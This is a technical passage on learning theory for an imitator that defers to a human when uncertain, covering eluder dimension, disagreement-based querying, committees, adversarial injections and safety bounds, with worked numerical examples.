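- Doubling the weights and the constant that feed a ReLU unit and halving the weights on its output also changes nothing.
- Two settings may predict 70 and 71 percent everywhere, and so give the same yes-or-no answers.

The number of possible situations also limits the number of rules. If only ten different situations can come up, there are at most 1,024 yes-or-no rules, however large the network is.

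A safer way to show that a class is large is to find situations for which the model can learn any combination of answers. If there are v such situations, the class contains at least 2ᵛ different rules, and its eluder dimension is at least v. Researchers can partly test for this by training a model on random answers, though a model that fits a few random combinations may not fit them all.

Training often changes only a small part of the model. Oh and Gobet, like the developers of Centaur, kept the original weights fixed and trained an adapter, a limited-rank set of additional weights. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, an adapter of rank 8 has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million. A higher rank could make up for a smaller model. With an adapter of rank 64, the model with 0.6 billion parameters reached a loss of 0.513, close to the 0.516 that the model with 14 billion reached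 with rank 4.

Counting only the adapter's settings greatly lowers the upper limit on the number of rules, but it doesn't guarantee a small eluder dimension. A ReLU unit with 21 parameters can have a dimension in the millions. The number of parameters, whether small or large, is therefore not a reliable indicator of the eluder dimension.

### From a large dimension to many queries

An imitator may ask far fewer than a billion questions even if the eluder dimension is a billion. The dimension is a maximum over targets, over orders of situations, and over all the rules in the class that might serve as witnesses. An actual person, workload and training method may all be far from that worst case.

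But the worst target is often an ordinary person. For the ReLU unit it is the function that is 0 everywhere, for the bilinear model it is someone with no preferences, and for the suppliers it is a manager who flags nobody. Each describes a person who makes no exceptions. Such a person is hard to imitate with certainty because the learner has to rule out every exception they might have made. So these examples give little support to the hope that real people are easier targets than the theory assumes.

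The order of situations may do more to reduce how often the learner asks, but random order is not enough by itself. Suppose that, for the ReLU unit with 20 features, the features of each claim point in a uniformly random direction. The target is 0 everywhere, the answers are exact, and the learner asks whenever two functions that fit the earlier answers differ by more than 0.1 on the new claim. A detector for the new claim fits those answers unless an earlier claim lies close to the new one, which has a chance of less than one in 70 million for each earlier claim. The learner therefore asks in more than 99 percent of the first million rounds.

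Real claims are spread unevenly in 20 dimensions. Suppose they fall into 500 tight groups, with any two claims in a group at most 0.025 apart. A unit's output changes by at most twice the distance between two claims, so functions that agree on one claim in a group differ by at most 0.1 on the rest. The learner then needs at most 500 queries, even though the class is the same and an opponent chooses the order of the claims. The number of queries thus depends heavily on how similar the cases are, which the eluder dimension of the class does not measure.

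The third maximum, over witnesses, includes functions that training would probably never produce. A network trained on a manager's decisions is unlikely to become a detector for one odd profile that never appeared in her records. A learner that trains several networks and asks only when they disagree ignores most of the witnesses that make the dimension large. In the double-pendulum comparison, such a learner made far fewer queries than the one that asked at every step. The results of Oh and Gobet suggest that the networks would disagree mainly on new kinds of experiments. Their models' losses differed greatly on the new experiments, so the models must have made different predictions there. On familiar experiments the losses were nearly equal, which is consistent with similar predictions but doesn't prove them.

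By ignoring those witnesses, the learner also gives up the guarantee against them. Suppose the manager always flags one supplier that doesn't appear in the training data but otherwise looks like all the others. Every trained network predicts that she will pass its claims, so the networks agree and the learner doesn't ask. The learner gets each of these claims wrong and never finds out. If the supplier sends one claim in 10,000, these errors barely lower average accuracy, which makes it the wrong measure if that supplier is a fraudster.

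Li and colleagues mention several studies in which guarantees based on the eluder dimension were too loose. Those guarantees apply to learners that try to earn rewards, but for a learner that must never err, the eluder dimension is exactly the number of times it must ask in the worst case. A program that imitates people with a large neural network and rarely asks must therefore rely on something else, such as repetitive cases, a narrower class or a tolerance for some errors.

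## Whether the measures can be computed or estimated

A designer who wants to predict how often an imitator will ask must compute some measures and estimate others. The eluder dimension, the KWIK dimension and the star number depend only on the class, which the designer chose, so finding them requires computation but no data about the person being imitated. The disagreement coefficient also depends on the rule that person follows and on how often each situation occurs. The designer knows neither, so the coefficient has to be estimated from data.

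### Computing the measures from a table of answers

Suppose the class is small enough to write out as a table, with a row for each rule and a column for each situation. With N rules, the VC dimension can't exceed log₂ N, so a program can find it by testing only sets of up to log₂ N situations. A large table still has too many such sets to test. With a million rules and a million situations, the limit is 19 situations per set, and there are about 10⁹⁷ sets of that size.

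Even approximating the VC or Littlestone dimension efficiently is probably impossible. *Improved Inapproximability of VC Dimension and Littlestone's Dimension via (Unbalanced) Biclique* (Manurangsi, 2022) shows that no polynomial-time method, meaning one whose running time grows like a fixed power of the table's size n, can always come within a factor of either dimension that grows more slowly than log n. The result assumes a strengthened form of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common conjecture about how long it takes to solve logic problems. A method that outputs 1 for every table already comes within a factor of log n.

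The VC dimension is easier to compute for tables in which each rule flags few situations. Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues (2025), in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension*, point out that if a set of situations can receive every combination of answers, some rule must flag the whole set. A program therefore needs to test only subsets of the situations each rule flags. If no rule flags more than ten, that is at most 1,024 sets per rule.

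The eluder dimension can be as large as N − 1, so the limit of log₂ N doesn't apply. We can see what a program would have to find by fixing a target and marking every cell of the table where a rule's answer differs from the target's. The table below is marked this way for claim sizes 1 to 4, with a manager who flags nothing as the target.

| Witness | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
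| Threshold 1 | × | × | × | × |
| Threshold 2 | | × | × | × |
| Threshold 3 | | | × | × |
| Threshold 4 | | | | × |

An eluder sequence is an ordered choice of rows and columns in which every diagonal cell is marked and every cell to the left of the diagonal is blank. In a star set, the cells to the right of the diagonal are blank too.

If a graph joins each rule to the situations on which it agrees with the target, an eluder sequence is exactly what graph theorists call a "semi-ladder". Manurangsi (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of (Extended) Threshold Dimension and (Semi-)Ladder Index*, proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a graph contains a semi-ladder of a given length. A polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Any pattern of agreement can occur in some class, so finding the eluder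 dimension around a given target is just as hard.

Approximation doesn't help much. If the graph instead joins each rule to the situations on which it differs from the target, a star set is what graph theorists call an induced matching. *Graph Products Revisited* (Chalermsook, Laekhanukit and Nanongkai, 2012) shows that, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method can approximate the largest induced matching to within a factor of n^(1−c) for any c above 0, where n now counts rules and situations together. The paper proves the same for semi-induced matchings, a looser pattern whose largest size is always between one and two times the eluder dimension around the target. For large tables, a fast method therefore can't guarantee much better than the trivial factor of n. A theorem about the corresponding matchings in *On the hardness of deciding the equality* (2018) implies that even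 deciding whether the star number and the eluder dimension around a given target are equal is NP-hard.

Computing the dimension of a whole class is also hard, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for computing e(f), the dimension around a single target f. Suppose a company has t branch offices, each with the same m situations. A new class contains the rules that follow one of the original rules in one office and agree with f in all the others. Around f, each office contributes e(f), so the dimension is t · e(f). Around any other rule, the office where it differs from f contributes at most m and the others at most e(f) each. The dimension of the new class is therefore between t · e(f) and t · e(f) + m. If t is greater than m, dividing this dimension by t and rounding down gives e(f).

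These results concern arbitrary tables and, as Daga and Ramu note, don't rule out simple formulas for structured families such as intervals. The exact values for thresholds and parities came from the structure of those families. When Daga and Ramu checked their own formulas by computer, they used the general method for the Littlestone dimension only up to 16 points, and used the structure of intervals beyond that.

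A learner can use CAL without knowing any of these numbers. In each round it only has to check whether any two surviving rules disagree on the current example.

### Limits from rank and from searches

The eluder dimension of a class is at most the rank of its table, which is quick to compute. If we code the answers as 0 and 1 and subtract the target's row from every other row, an eluder sequence becomes a triangular matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, so its rows are linearly independent. The target is itself a row of the table, so the subtraction can't produce more independent rows than the table already had. *Two-Sided Dimension Bounds for the Peterson Hit Problem* (2026) uses the same argument about triangular matrices for tables of zeros and ones, in a different branch of mathematics.

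The argument works in any number system that allows division, and the choice of system can change the rank a great deal. For the parities over 10 bits, the rank is 1,023 in ordinary arithmetic but 10 in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, which is the true eluder dimension. A random table with 1,000 rules and 1,000 situations almost always has rank close to 1,000, but the eluder dimension of most such tables is only of order log 1,000.

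A program can be used to find a lower bound on the eluder dimension by searching for an eluder sequence, since the dimension is at least the length of any such sequence. Anyone can check the result by comparing the witnesses with the target, which takes 500,500 comparisons for a sequence of length 1,000.

Failing to find a long sequence does not show that the dimension is small. For example, thresholds on 1,000 claim sizes have dimension 1,000. Suppose a manager flags claims from 600 up. If a program tries sizes 599 and 600 first, it stops with a sequence of length 2, because those two answers determine all the others. If it tries the sizes in random order, it finds a sequence of length 14 or so on average, and a thousand such attempts would almost certainly not produce one of length 50.

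To search for a witness among neural networks, the program trains one to match the target on the situations already in the sequence and differ from it on a new one. If training succeeds, the network is a valid witness regardless of the training method. If training fails, there may be no witness, or the method may have missed it.

### Log-determinants for linear and kernel models

For linear models, the feature vectors of past cases can give a better upper bound than the number of features does. By the result of Huang and colleagues on information gain, each situation in an ε-eluder sequence multiplies a certain determinant by more than 3/2. No situation can appear twice in such a sequence, as *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) notes, and adding situations never lowers the determinant. For a fixed collection of cases, the eluder dimension is therefore less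 than

log det(I + ΦᵀΦ/λ) / log(3/2), with λ = (ε/2S)²

where Φ is the matrix with one row of features per case and S is the largest allowed length of the weight vector. For kernel models, the table of similarities between cases takes the place of ΦᵀΦ.

Suppose an office has 10,000 past claims with ten features each. The feature vectors have length at most 1, but eight of the features never exceed 0.001 in absolute value. Let S = 1 and ε = 0.1, so that 1/λ = 400.

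1. The determinant is at most the product of the diagonal entries, each of which is 1 plus 400 times the sum of one feature's squares over all claims.
2. For each of the eight small features, that sum is at most 10,000 · 0.001² = 0.01, which gives an entry of at most 5.
3. The sums for the two large features add up to at most 10,000. Their product is largest when they are equal, which gives two entries of 2,000,001.
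4. The logarithm of 2,000,001² · 5⁸ is about 41.9, and dividing by log(3/2) ≈ 0.405 gives 103.3. The dimension is at most 103.
5. A sequence of 103 claims has a much smaller determinant than the full set of 10,000. Repeating the calculation with 103 claims lowers the limit to 49, and repeating it with 49 lowers it to 45, where it stays.

The bound for arbitrary claims with ten features was 224. The improvement holds only while new claims look like the old ones in the eight small features.

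A designer can also skip the dimension and count the queries directly. In a linear model with a fixed confidence radius, the width of a prediction depends on the features of the earlier queries but not on the answers. If the learner asks whenever the width exceeds a tolerance, a program can count how often the learner would have asked about last year's claims without any answers from the manager. For kernel models, *Tighter Confidence Bounds for Sequential Kernel Regression* (2024) shows that the number of rounds with a large width is at most of the order of the maximum information gain.

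### Linearized neural networks

One can apply these formulas to a neural network by replacing the network with its linearization, the linear model that describes how the network's predictions change when its parameters move slightly from their current values. The features of a situation are then the rates at which the prediction changes with each parameter.

The result can be badly wrong for the network itself. For example, if the single ReLU unit with 20 features has weights of 0 and a constant of −1, it outputs 0 in every situation, even after small changes to its parameters. All the features of the linearization are therefore 0, so the determinant is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the formula gives a bound of zero queries. Yet by the bound of Li and colleagues, the eluder dimension of the full class at tolerance 0.1 is more than 9.7 million.

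With a constant of +1, the unit is active in every situation, so the linearization is an ordinary linear model with 21 features and a dimension below 1,000. This figure is also wrong for the full class. The full class has such a large dimension because it contains detectors, and the linearization omits the parameter changes that produce them by switching the unit off in most situations.

A learner can use the linearized model as its class, and the bounds then hold for that learner. But the learner gives up the flexibility that a network was chosen for, and the class may no longer contain the person's rule.

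### Estimating the disagreement coefficient

The coefficient compares a radius r with the probability that rules within error r of the target disagree. One way to estimate it uses a model f̂ already trained on the person's answers as a stand-in for the target:

1. Draw a random sample of situations from the imitator's workload. They don't need labels.
2. For each one, try to train a model that gives the opposite answer there but differs from f̂ on at most a fraction r of situations. Check that fraction on a separate sample.
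3. Record the share of situations for which this succeeds, and divide it by r.
4. Repeat for several values of r and take the largest ratio.

If f̂ has error η, every rule within r of the true target lies within r + η of f̂. A search within r + η of f̂ therefore covers all of these rules, though it may also include others.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the success rate over 10,000 sampled situations is within 0.014 of its long-run value with 95 percent confidence. If the search succeeds for 2,400 of them at r = 0.01, the region of disagreement around f̂ has probability at least about 0.226, so the coefficient around f̂ is at least about 23. Small radii need many more samples, because dividing by r magnifies the error. At r = 0.001, a margin of 0.014 in the probability becomes 14 in the coefficient. Reducing that margin to 1 takes about 1.8 million samples, each of which requires a training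 run.

The margin accounts only for sampling error. Each success proves that a suitable model exists, but a search may fail because training missed such a model. If the region of disagreement covers 60 percent of situations and the search finds a model for a quarter of those, the success rate will settle at 15 percent, and a larger sample will only narrow the margin around that figure. The procedure therefore gives a lower bound on disagreement, but a designer who wants to promise few queries needs an upper bound.

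### Selective classification and compression

For simple classes with fixed answers, past labels can provide that upper bound. The method is related to selective classification, where a classifier may decline to answer. A selective classifier that must never err declines exactly when CAL would query. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied selective classification in 2010, and Hanneke connects the star number to a dimension from their work.

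The bound relies on compressing the record. Among t labeled situations drawn at random, find a small subset whose answers leave the same version space as all t, for example by dropping answers one at a time as long as the version space doesn't change. Suppose n answers remain. They alone determine the region of disagreement, and none of the other t − n situations lies in it. If the region had a large probability, so many draws would be unlikely to miss it. Allowing for every subset that might have remained, the probability of the region is, with confidence 1 − δ, at most

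(ln C(t, n) + ln((t + 1)/δ)) / (t − n)

where C(t, n) is the number of ways to choose n situations out of t. For thresholds, two answers are enough. With 10,000 claims and δ = 0.05, the chance of a query on the next claim is then at most 0.3 percent. If 100 answers remain, the limit is 5.7 percent, and with 500 it is 21 percent.

A simpler way to estimate the chance of a query is to leave out one situation at a time and count the answers that don't follow from the rest. By the symmetry argument used for the star number, this count divided by t equals, on average, the chance of a query in round t. For thresholds, the estimate is at most 2 in 10,000, far below the guaranteed bound of 0.3 percent.

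Both calculations require a reliable test of whether one answer follows from others. This test is easy for thresholds and feasible for half-spaces, but for a neural network it again requires searching for a witness. If the search misses witnesses, the subset will be too small and the bound too low.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

When answers are noisy, no rule fits them all, so researchers study the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. They call this group a Rashomon set, and they call conflicts among its predictions predictive multiplicity. The share of situations on which these models conflict is analogous to the size of the region of disagreement, but queries may be able to settle only a small part of those conflicts.

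Suppose the manager's decisions are coin flips on half of all claims and consistent on the other half. Any two models that get the consistent half right are equally accurate, whatever they predict for the coin flips. The models in the Rashomon set therefore disagree about half of all claims, however many answers the manager gives.

Models that are equally accurate on one kind of situation can also differ widely on another. Among the eight models of human choice that Oh and Gobet compared most closely, the gap in loss between the best and worst was almost nine times as large on new experiments as on familiar ones. A measurement of disagreement therefore applies only to the kinds of situations sampled.

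### Situations too rare to appear in the data

Even a perfect search can't make up for situations missing from the data. Suppose two managers give the same answers except on claims in one foreign currency, which make up a fraction p of all claims. After n random claims, the chance that none has been in that currency is (1 − p)ⁿ. Until one is, the two managers' records are identical, so no calculation from those records can tell the managers apart. On average, the first such claim arrives after 1/p claims. If p is one in 10,000, the chance that the records still match is 90 percent after 1,000 claims, 37 percent after 10,000 and 5 percent after 30,000.

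If the designer included both managers' rules in the class, CAL will still ask when the first foreign claim arrives. The earlier records could not have shown that both rules were needed. A learner whose class contains only one of them will answer without asking, and will be wrong for one of the managers.

Knowing that a rule is good can also take more labels than finding it. Hanneke's *Activized Learning* describes a result by Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan about learners that decide for themselves when they have enough labels for a given accuracy. For some targets and distributions, no such learner needs fewer labels than one that receives them for random situations. This limitation disappears if the learner only has to find an accurate rule, without knowing when it has done so. For example, if the manager flags no supplier, a learner that always predicts "no" is right from the beginning but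 can't be sure until it has asked about every supplier. An imitator that decides on its own when to stop asking has to know that its rule is accurate.

A query rate that has fallen may also rise again when the situations change. If no situation becomes more than M times as likely as before, the chance of a query rises by at most a factor of M. For M = 20, a learner that asked in 0.1 percent of rounds would then ask in at most 2 percent. But if the new situations had probability zero before, no finite M exists. Suppose a learner has learned the manager's thresholds for 49 kinds of expense and hardly ever asks, and then the company starts to reimburse a fiftieth kind, with 1,000 possible claim sizes. An opponent can force 1,000 more queries, as many for this kind as if the learner had never seen a claim.

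### Committees of models

Because a complete search for disagreement is difficult, many systems train several models and ask the human when the models disagree. An early version with a theoretical guarantee is Query by Committee, which Freund, Seung, Shamir and Tishby analyzed in 1997. Hanneke describes it as a Bayesian variant of CAL that also takes into account how much the rules disagree. If each query yields at least a fixed amount of information on average, Query by Committee needs exponentially fewer labels than known results give for learning from random examples.

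A committee finds some disagreements much more easily than others. Suppose a fraction q of the surviving rules gives the minority answer in a situation, and the committee consists of k survivors drawn at random. The chance that all members agree, so that the learner doesn't ask, is

(1 − q)ᵏ + qᵏ

If the rules split evenly on an input, a committee of ten rules drawn at random will miss the disagreement 0.2 percent of the time. If only one rule in 1,000 dissents, as with single exceptions, the committee will miss it 99 percent of the time. A committee would need about 3,000 members to notice that dissent 95 percent of the time.

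Such oversights matter less if the person's rule is also drawn at random from the survivors, because a rare answer is then unlikely to be hers. The chance that the committee is unanimous and wrong is q(1 − q)ᵏ + (1 − q)qᵏ. Whatever the value of q, this chance is at most about 3.5 percent for ten members and about 0.4 percent for 100.

This guarantee assumes that the person is drawn in the same way as the committee's members. Networks trained on the same records by the same method don't meet that condition. They may all make the same mistake, as with the flagged supplier that was missing from the training data. If they share an error in 2 percent of situations, the rate of undetected errors can't fall below 2 percent, however many networks the designer adds. Training the networks from different starting values or on different subsets of the records can make them more varied, but it can't supply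 answers that the records don't contain.

Networks can also disagree when there is little left to learn. In the double-pendulum comparison, EnsembleDAgger made hundreds of further queries after reaching expert level. That comparison counted queries and measured performance within a single simulated task, so it can't show how often all members of an ensemble would make the same mistake in situations that none of them was trained on.

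## Assumptions that keep the number of queries small

A designer who cannot measure how often an imitator will ask can instead make an assumption that, in theory, keeps the number of queries small. Earlier sections covered three ways to reduce that number: permitting a few mistakes, considering only rules close to the target, and asking only where the manager's more likely answer is in doubt. Other assumptions restrict the class of rules, the situations or the errors that matter, and a real person can violate any of them.

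### Fixed features and low-rank language models

Suppose the designer fixes d features of each situation in advance, for example by taking them from the last layer of a network trained on other data, and the learner adjusts only the weights on those features. Russo and Van Roy's bound for linear functions then applies, however large the network is. With d = 1,000, a weight vector of length at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the eluder dimension is at most about 34,000.

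This assumption fails if the manager relies on something the features leave out. For example, if the features include a claim's size and date but not its supplier, no choice of weights can reproduce a rule about one supplier.

Some evidence suggests that a modest number of features can capture much of a language model's behavior. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables from the outputs of language models. Each row is an opening piece of text, and each column is a possible continuation plus one further token (a word or part of a word). Each entry is the token's logit, meaning the logarithm of its probability after the opening and continuation, minus the average logarithm over all tokens. If the table has rank d, every row is a weighted sum of d basic rows.

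This would help an imitator if the openings were records of different people's past answers and the continuations were new questions. Low rank would then mean that d fixed features of a question, weighted differently for each person, determine the logits of everyone's answers. But the main experiments used fragments of Wikipedia text, so they don't test whether people's answers have this structure.

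The tables also have low rank only approximately. The quality of the best approximation depends on the table's singular values, which measure the sizes of its successive components. For the model OLMo-7b, the i-th singular value falls roughly like 1/i^0.536. Golowich and colleagues point out that when the exponent is above 1/2, a fixed rank achieves any given relative accuracy however large the table grows, whereas below 1/2 the necessary rank grows with the table. OLMo-7b's exponent is only just above 1/2, so even if the same law held for an infinite table, an approximation with a relative error of 1/2 would still need a rank of more than 100 million.

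A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), measured the average error of approximations with rank d from 5 to 500. The error fell roughly like 1/d^0.1, so halving it takes about 1,000 times the rank. The paper's guarantee for learning such models requires the error to fall like a much higher power of 1/d. A small average error also allows large errors in rare situations, which a learner that must always be accurate can't accept.

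Low rank doesn't limit the number of queries unless the features are fixed. Suppose a form has 20 yes-or-no fields, and each field gets a 1 if it matches a chosen pattern and a 0 if it doesn't. The product of these values is 1 for one form out of 1,048,576 and 0 for all others. A model can scale this product to get its logits, so that it flags that form almost certainly and every other form half the time. Its table of logits has rank 1 because, wherever the fields are split, the product is one factor from the opening fields times one from the rest. The class of all rank-1 models therefore contains a detector for every form, and its eluder dimension at tolerance 0.1 is at least 1,048,576.

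The method of Golowich and colleagues also requires queries that people can't answer. Each query must return the logits of every possible next token after a text the learner chooses, whereas a person gives only an answer, and estimating even one probability takes many such answers. Ordinary samples can't replace these queries in general, because models of rank 2 can already express parities with noisy answers, which researchers widely believe no efficient method can learn.

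### A representation shared by many people

If nobody knows the right features, a learner may still be able to find them by studying many people who all use them. Wang and colleagues consider a series of tasks that share one unknown representation, which turns each situation into k numbers. Each task has its own prediction layer. For an imitator, each task could be to imitate a different manager, where all the managers look at the same few aspects of a claim but weigh them differently.

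The learner keeps a provisional representation and treats each new manager as follows:

1. It collects a few of her answers and fits only a prediction layer, leaving the representation unchanged.
2. If the fit is good enough, it uses that layer for her and moves on.
3. If the fit is poor, it collects more of her answers and refits the representation to all the managers for whom this test has failed.

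The task-eluder dimension limits how often the test can fail. It is the length of the longest list of tasks, all built on one true representation, in which every task is informative. A task is informative if some other representation works for all the earlier tasks but not for this one. This means that its extra losses on the earlier tasks add up to at most ε with suitable layers, but its extra loss on the new task exceeds ε/2 with every layer. Wang and colleagues prove that the dimension is at most twice the number of representations or of layers, whichever is smaller. If the representation and layers are both linear, it is at most of order k · log(1/ε), even when each situation starts with thousands of features.

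In simulations with 50 tasks and little noise, the learner fitted its representation three times for k = 3, about five times for k = 5 and eight times for k = 8.

The dimension doesn't limit how many answers each manager has to give. For T managers and d original features, the total number of answers in the linear case is of order (kT + dk³)/ε², up to logarithmic factors. With 10,000 managers, 1,000 features, k = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is about 1,750 answers per manager, of which 500 are for the test. Learning 1,000 weights separately for each manager would take on the order of 100,000 answers per manager. With more managers, each would give fewer answers towards learning the representation, but would still have to answer the 500 test questions.

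For these figures to hold, the managers' claims must come from the same distribution, and one representation in the class must suit all the managers. The learner must also know how noisy each manager is, or at least an upper limit. Otherwise it can't tell whether a manager who fits poorly is inconsistent or looks at something the representation leaves out. Wang and colleagues show that distinguishing these two cases can take on the order of √d answers even in a simple linear problem.

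The test measures average loss over random claims, so it will almost certainly miss a manager's rare exceptions if the representation can't express them.

### Random situations with injected ones

In many offices most claims are routine, but a few come from people trying to deceive the system. Goel and colleagues model this as a stream of independently drawn situations into which an adversary may inject any number of others. The learner never finds out which were injected. The same fixed rule determines all answers, including those for injected situations. The learner may abstain, and its score counts every mistake but counts abstentions only on situations that were not injected.

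CAL already does well by this measure if the star number s is finite and the adversary fixes the injected claims and their positions in advance. The symmetry argument for the star number then still holds for the clean claims, so CAL asks about the m-th clean claim with probability at most s/m, however many claims the adversary injects.

CAL can still ask about every injected claim. The score ignores these queries, but the manager has to answer them.

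For classes with an infinite star number, CAL may ask about nearly all clean situations too, so a learner has to risk some mistakes. Goel and colleagues showed that a learner that knows the distribution of the clean situations can keep its total of mistakes and clean abstentions to order d² · log T, where d is the VC dimension. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) gives their bound as at most d² · log T mistakes and 6d clean abstentions on average. For d = 10 and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is about 1,400 mistakes and 60 clean abstentions.

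Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, reduced the factor d² to d. For a set V of surviving rules, let ρₖ be the probability that the rules in V produce every combination of answers on k fresh clean draws. Their method tracks a weighted sum of these probabilities:

Θ(V) = 1 + βρ₁ + β²ρ₂ + … + βᵈρ_d

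The designer chooses β. A larger value leads to fewer abstentions and more mistakes.

1. When a situation arrives, the learner splits V into the rules that answer "yes" and those that answer "no", and computes Θ for each group.
2. If both values exceed three quarters of Θ(V), it abstains. Otherwise it gives the answer of the group with the larger value.
3. A mistake leaves the group with the smaller value, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. Since Θ starts at no more than (1 + β)ᵈ and never drops below 1, there can be at most d · ln(1 + β)/ln(4/3) mistakes.
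4. If k draws can receive every combination of answers within both groups, then V produces every combination on those draws together with the new situation. For a clean situation, the overlap between the two values of Θ is therefore at most Θ(V)/β on average. An abstention requires an overlap of more than half of Θ(V), which by Markov's inequality has probability at most 2/β.

When β equals the number of rounds, the learner abstains on at most two clean situations on average. For d = 10 and a million rounds, it makes at most 480 mistakes.

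The learner would have to know the distribution of clean situations very precisely. Edelman and Goel (2026), in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections*, note that the number of samples needed to estimate the necessary quantities directly grows like T to a power proportional to d. They also prove that without this knowledge, the total number of mistakes and clean abstentions can be of order √T even when d is 1.

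The hard case for a million rounds has about 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds. Each block draws at random from its own 1,000 options, of which the manager approves exactly one. One block is clean, and the adversary makes all the others look like it. If the learner abstains, the chance that the round was clean is about 1 in 1,000. If it answers "no" and the block's approved option hasn't yet turned up, the chance that it is wrong is also about 1 in 1,000. Either way, the expected total of wrong answers and abstentions on clean rounds is on the order of 1,000.

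When the distribution is unknown and the injections are fixed in advance, Blanchard and colleagues give a method that makes on the order of T^α mistakes and d · T^(1−α) clean abstentions, for any 0 ≤ α < 1. They prove that no method can do better in general, up to constant factors. If the adversary reacts to the learner, their bound for linear rules with p features grows by a factor of p⁵ (100,000 for ten features) and several logarithms.

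An imitator that defers can't simply adopt these methods, because they learn from their mistakes and the imitator sees the answer only when it asks. Blanchard and colleagues also treat the opposite case, where the answer stays hidden after an abstention. The bounds would apply to the imitator if someone later checked the decisions it made alone and if the manager answered injected claims by her usual rule. If a forged receipt fools her into approving a claim she would normally reject, her answer no longer follows that rule, and the guarantee fails.

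### Protection only against costly errors

Many errors do little harm, so a learner could ask less often if it only had to avoid those that can't be undone. In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances is the overall chance of avoiding it. The learner's regret is the mentor's overall chance minus the learner's. A learner with small regret can therefore still be unsafe if its mentor is careless.

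Their main assumption is local generalization. Suppose the learner is in situation x but does what the mentor would do in situation x′. The result is worse than doing what she would do in x by at most L times the distance between x and x′, for some constant L. A doctor's treatment for one patient should therefore be nearly as safe for a very similar patient.

Local generalization isn't enough by itself. Suppose one feature ranges from 0 to 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. The unsafe action's risk of catastrophe rises from zero at a section's edges to one in 20,000 in the middle, so local generalization holds with L = 1. A learner that asks 1,000 times in a million random situations learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. It has to guess in the rest and chooses the unsafe action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000.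 Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000, while the mentor avoids it with certainty. In the proof of the impossibility result by Plaut and colleagues, the number of sections grows with the number of rounds, so any learner that asks in a share of rounds that falls towards zero leaves most sections unexplored.

Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy is fixed and belongs to a known class. The class must have either finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with smoothed situations. Situations are smoothed if the adversary chooses the distribution each one is drawn from, and no region can be more than 1/σ times as likely as under uniform draws.

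The learner keeps weights on the policies in a finite approximation of the class and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor's answers. It asks at random with a small probability in every round. It also asks if the mentor has never answered with the proposed action in a situation close enough to the current one. The weights keep the number of wrong actions low, and the distance check limits the harm each one does.

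For n features and T rounds, and apart from logarithms and factors that don't depend on T, the bounds are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

share of rounds with a query: T^(−1/(4n+2))

With one feature and a million rounds, these come to a regret of 0.01 and queries in 10 percent of rounds. With ten features, they are 0.52 and 72 percent, and the share of queries would fall to 1 percent only after about 10⁸⁴ rounds. The theorem guarantees that the learner eventually becomes self-sufficient, but it is of little use to an imitator that must consider many features.

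In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the approach to environments where actions have lasting effects. Regret and the number of queries both grow more slowly there than the number of steps, even with infinitely many possible states.

Local generalization can fail in medicine. Two patients may have almost identical records, except that one is allergic to penicillin. If the allergy is one small entry among hundreds of features, the learner will treat the patients as similar, and copying the doctor's prescription from one to the other could be fatal. To prevent this, the features would have to place the two patients far apart, so someone must know in advance which small differences matter. Plaut and colleagues show that if every departure from the mentor's action counts as a catastrophe, their goal cannot be achieved for some classes, even with smoothed situations and a finite VC dimension.

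### Bounds that depend on the person's prior weight

A Bayesian learner gives every rule in its class a prior weight, with weights that add up to 1, and adjusts them as answers come in. Its prediction is the weighted average of what the rules predict. Let w be the prior weight of the manager's true rule. If the learner sees every answer, the expected total error of its predictions, summed over all future rounds, is at most

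ln(1/w)

where the error in each round is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* traces this result to Solomonoff's work of 1978. It holds because the average gives any sequence of answers at least w times the probability that the true rule gives it. However long the sequence, its logarithmic loss can therefore exceed the true rule's by at most ln(1/w).

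The class may be infinite. This doesn't contradict Hanneke's theorem that every infinite class with finitely many answers has infinite eluder dimension, because that dimension is a single limit for all targets. The Bayesian limit depends on the target's weight w. Infinitely many weights can add up to 1 only if some are arbitrarily small, so ln(1/w) has no upper limit across the class.

A small total error also doesn't guarantee few queries. The learner can't compute its own error, because that depends on the unknown rule, so it has to ask whenever a sufficiently plausible rule disagrees. When answers are fixed, the learner can run CAL on only the rules with a prior weight of at least w. There are at most 1/w of these, so it needs at most 1/w − 1 queries. If the manager's rule is among them, the learner never errs.

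For noisy answers, the paper gives error estimates that the learner can compute. Their total is of order (1/w) · ln(1/w) when all rules have equal weight. The table compares this total with the bound on the true error. The last column omits constants and the dependence on the tolerance.

| Prior weight of the person's rule | Limit on total error | Order of the number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 6,900 |
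| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 14 million |
| 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ | 69 | 9 · 10³¹ |

The last row is plausible. A common kind of prior halves a rule's weight for every additional bit needed to describe it. One hundred bits correspond to about 12 characters of text, and few people's habits can be described in so little text.

The number of queries reaches the worst case only if a single rule disagrees with the average in each round, as with single exceptions. Other runs can need far fewer, as in the travel agent simulation by Cohen and colleagues. Their imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its most plausible models assigns to it, and defers with the remaining probability. If those models give a flag probabilities of 70, 75 and 80 percent, the imitator flags the claim 70 percent of the time, passes it 20 percent of the time and defers 10 percent of the time.

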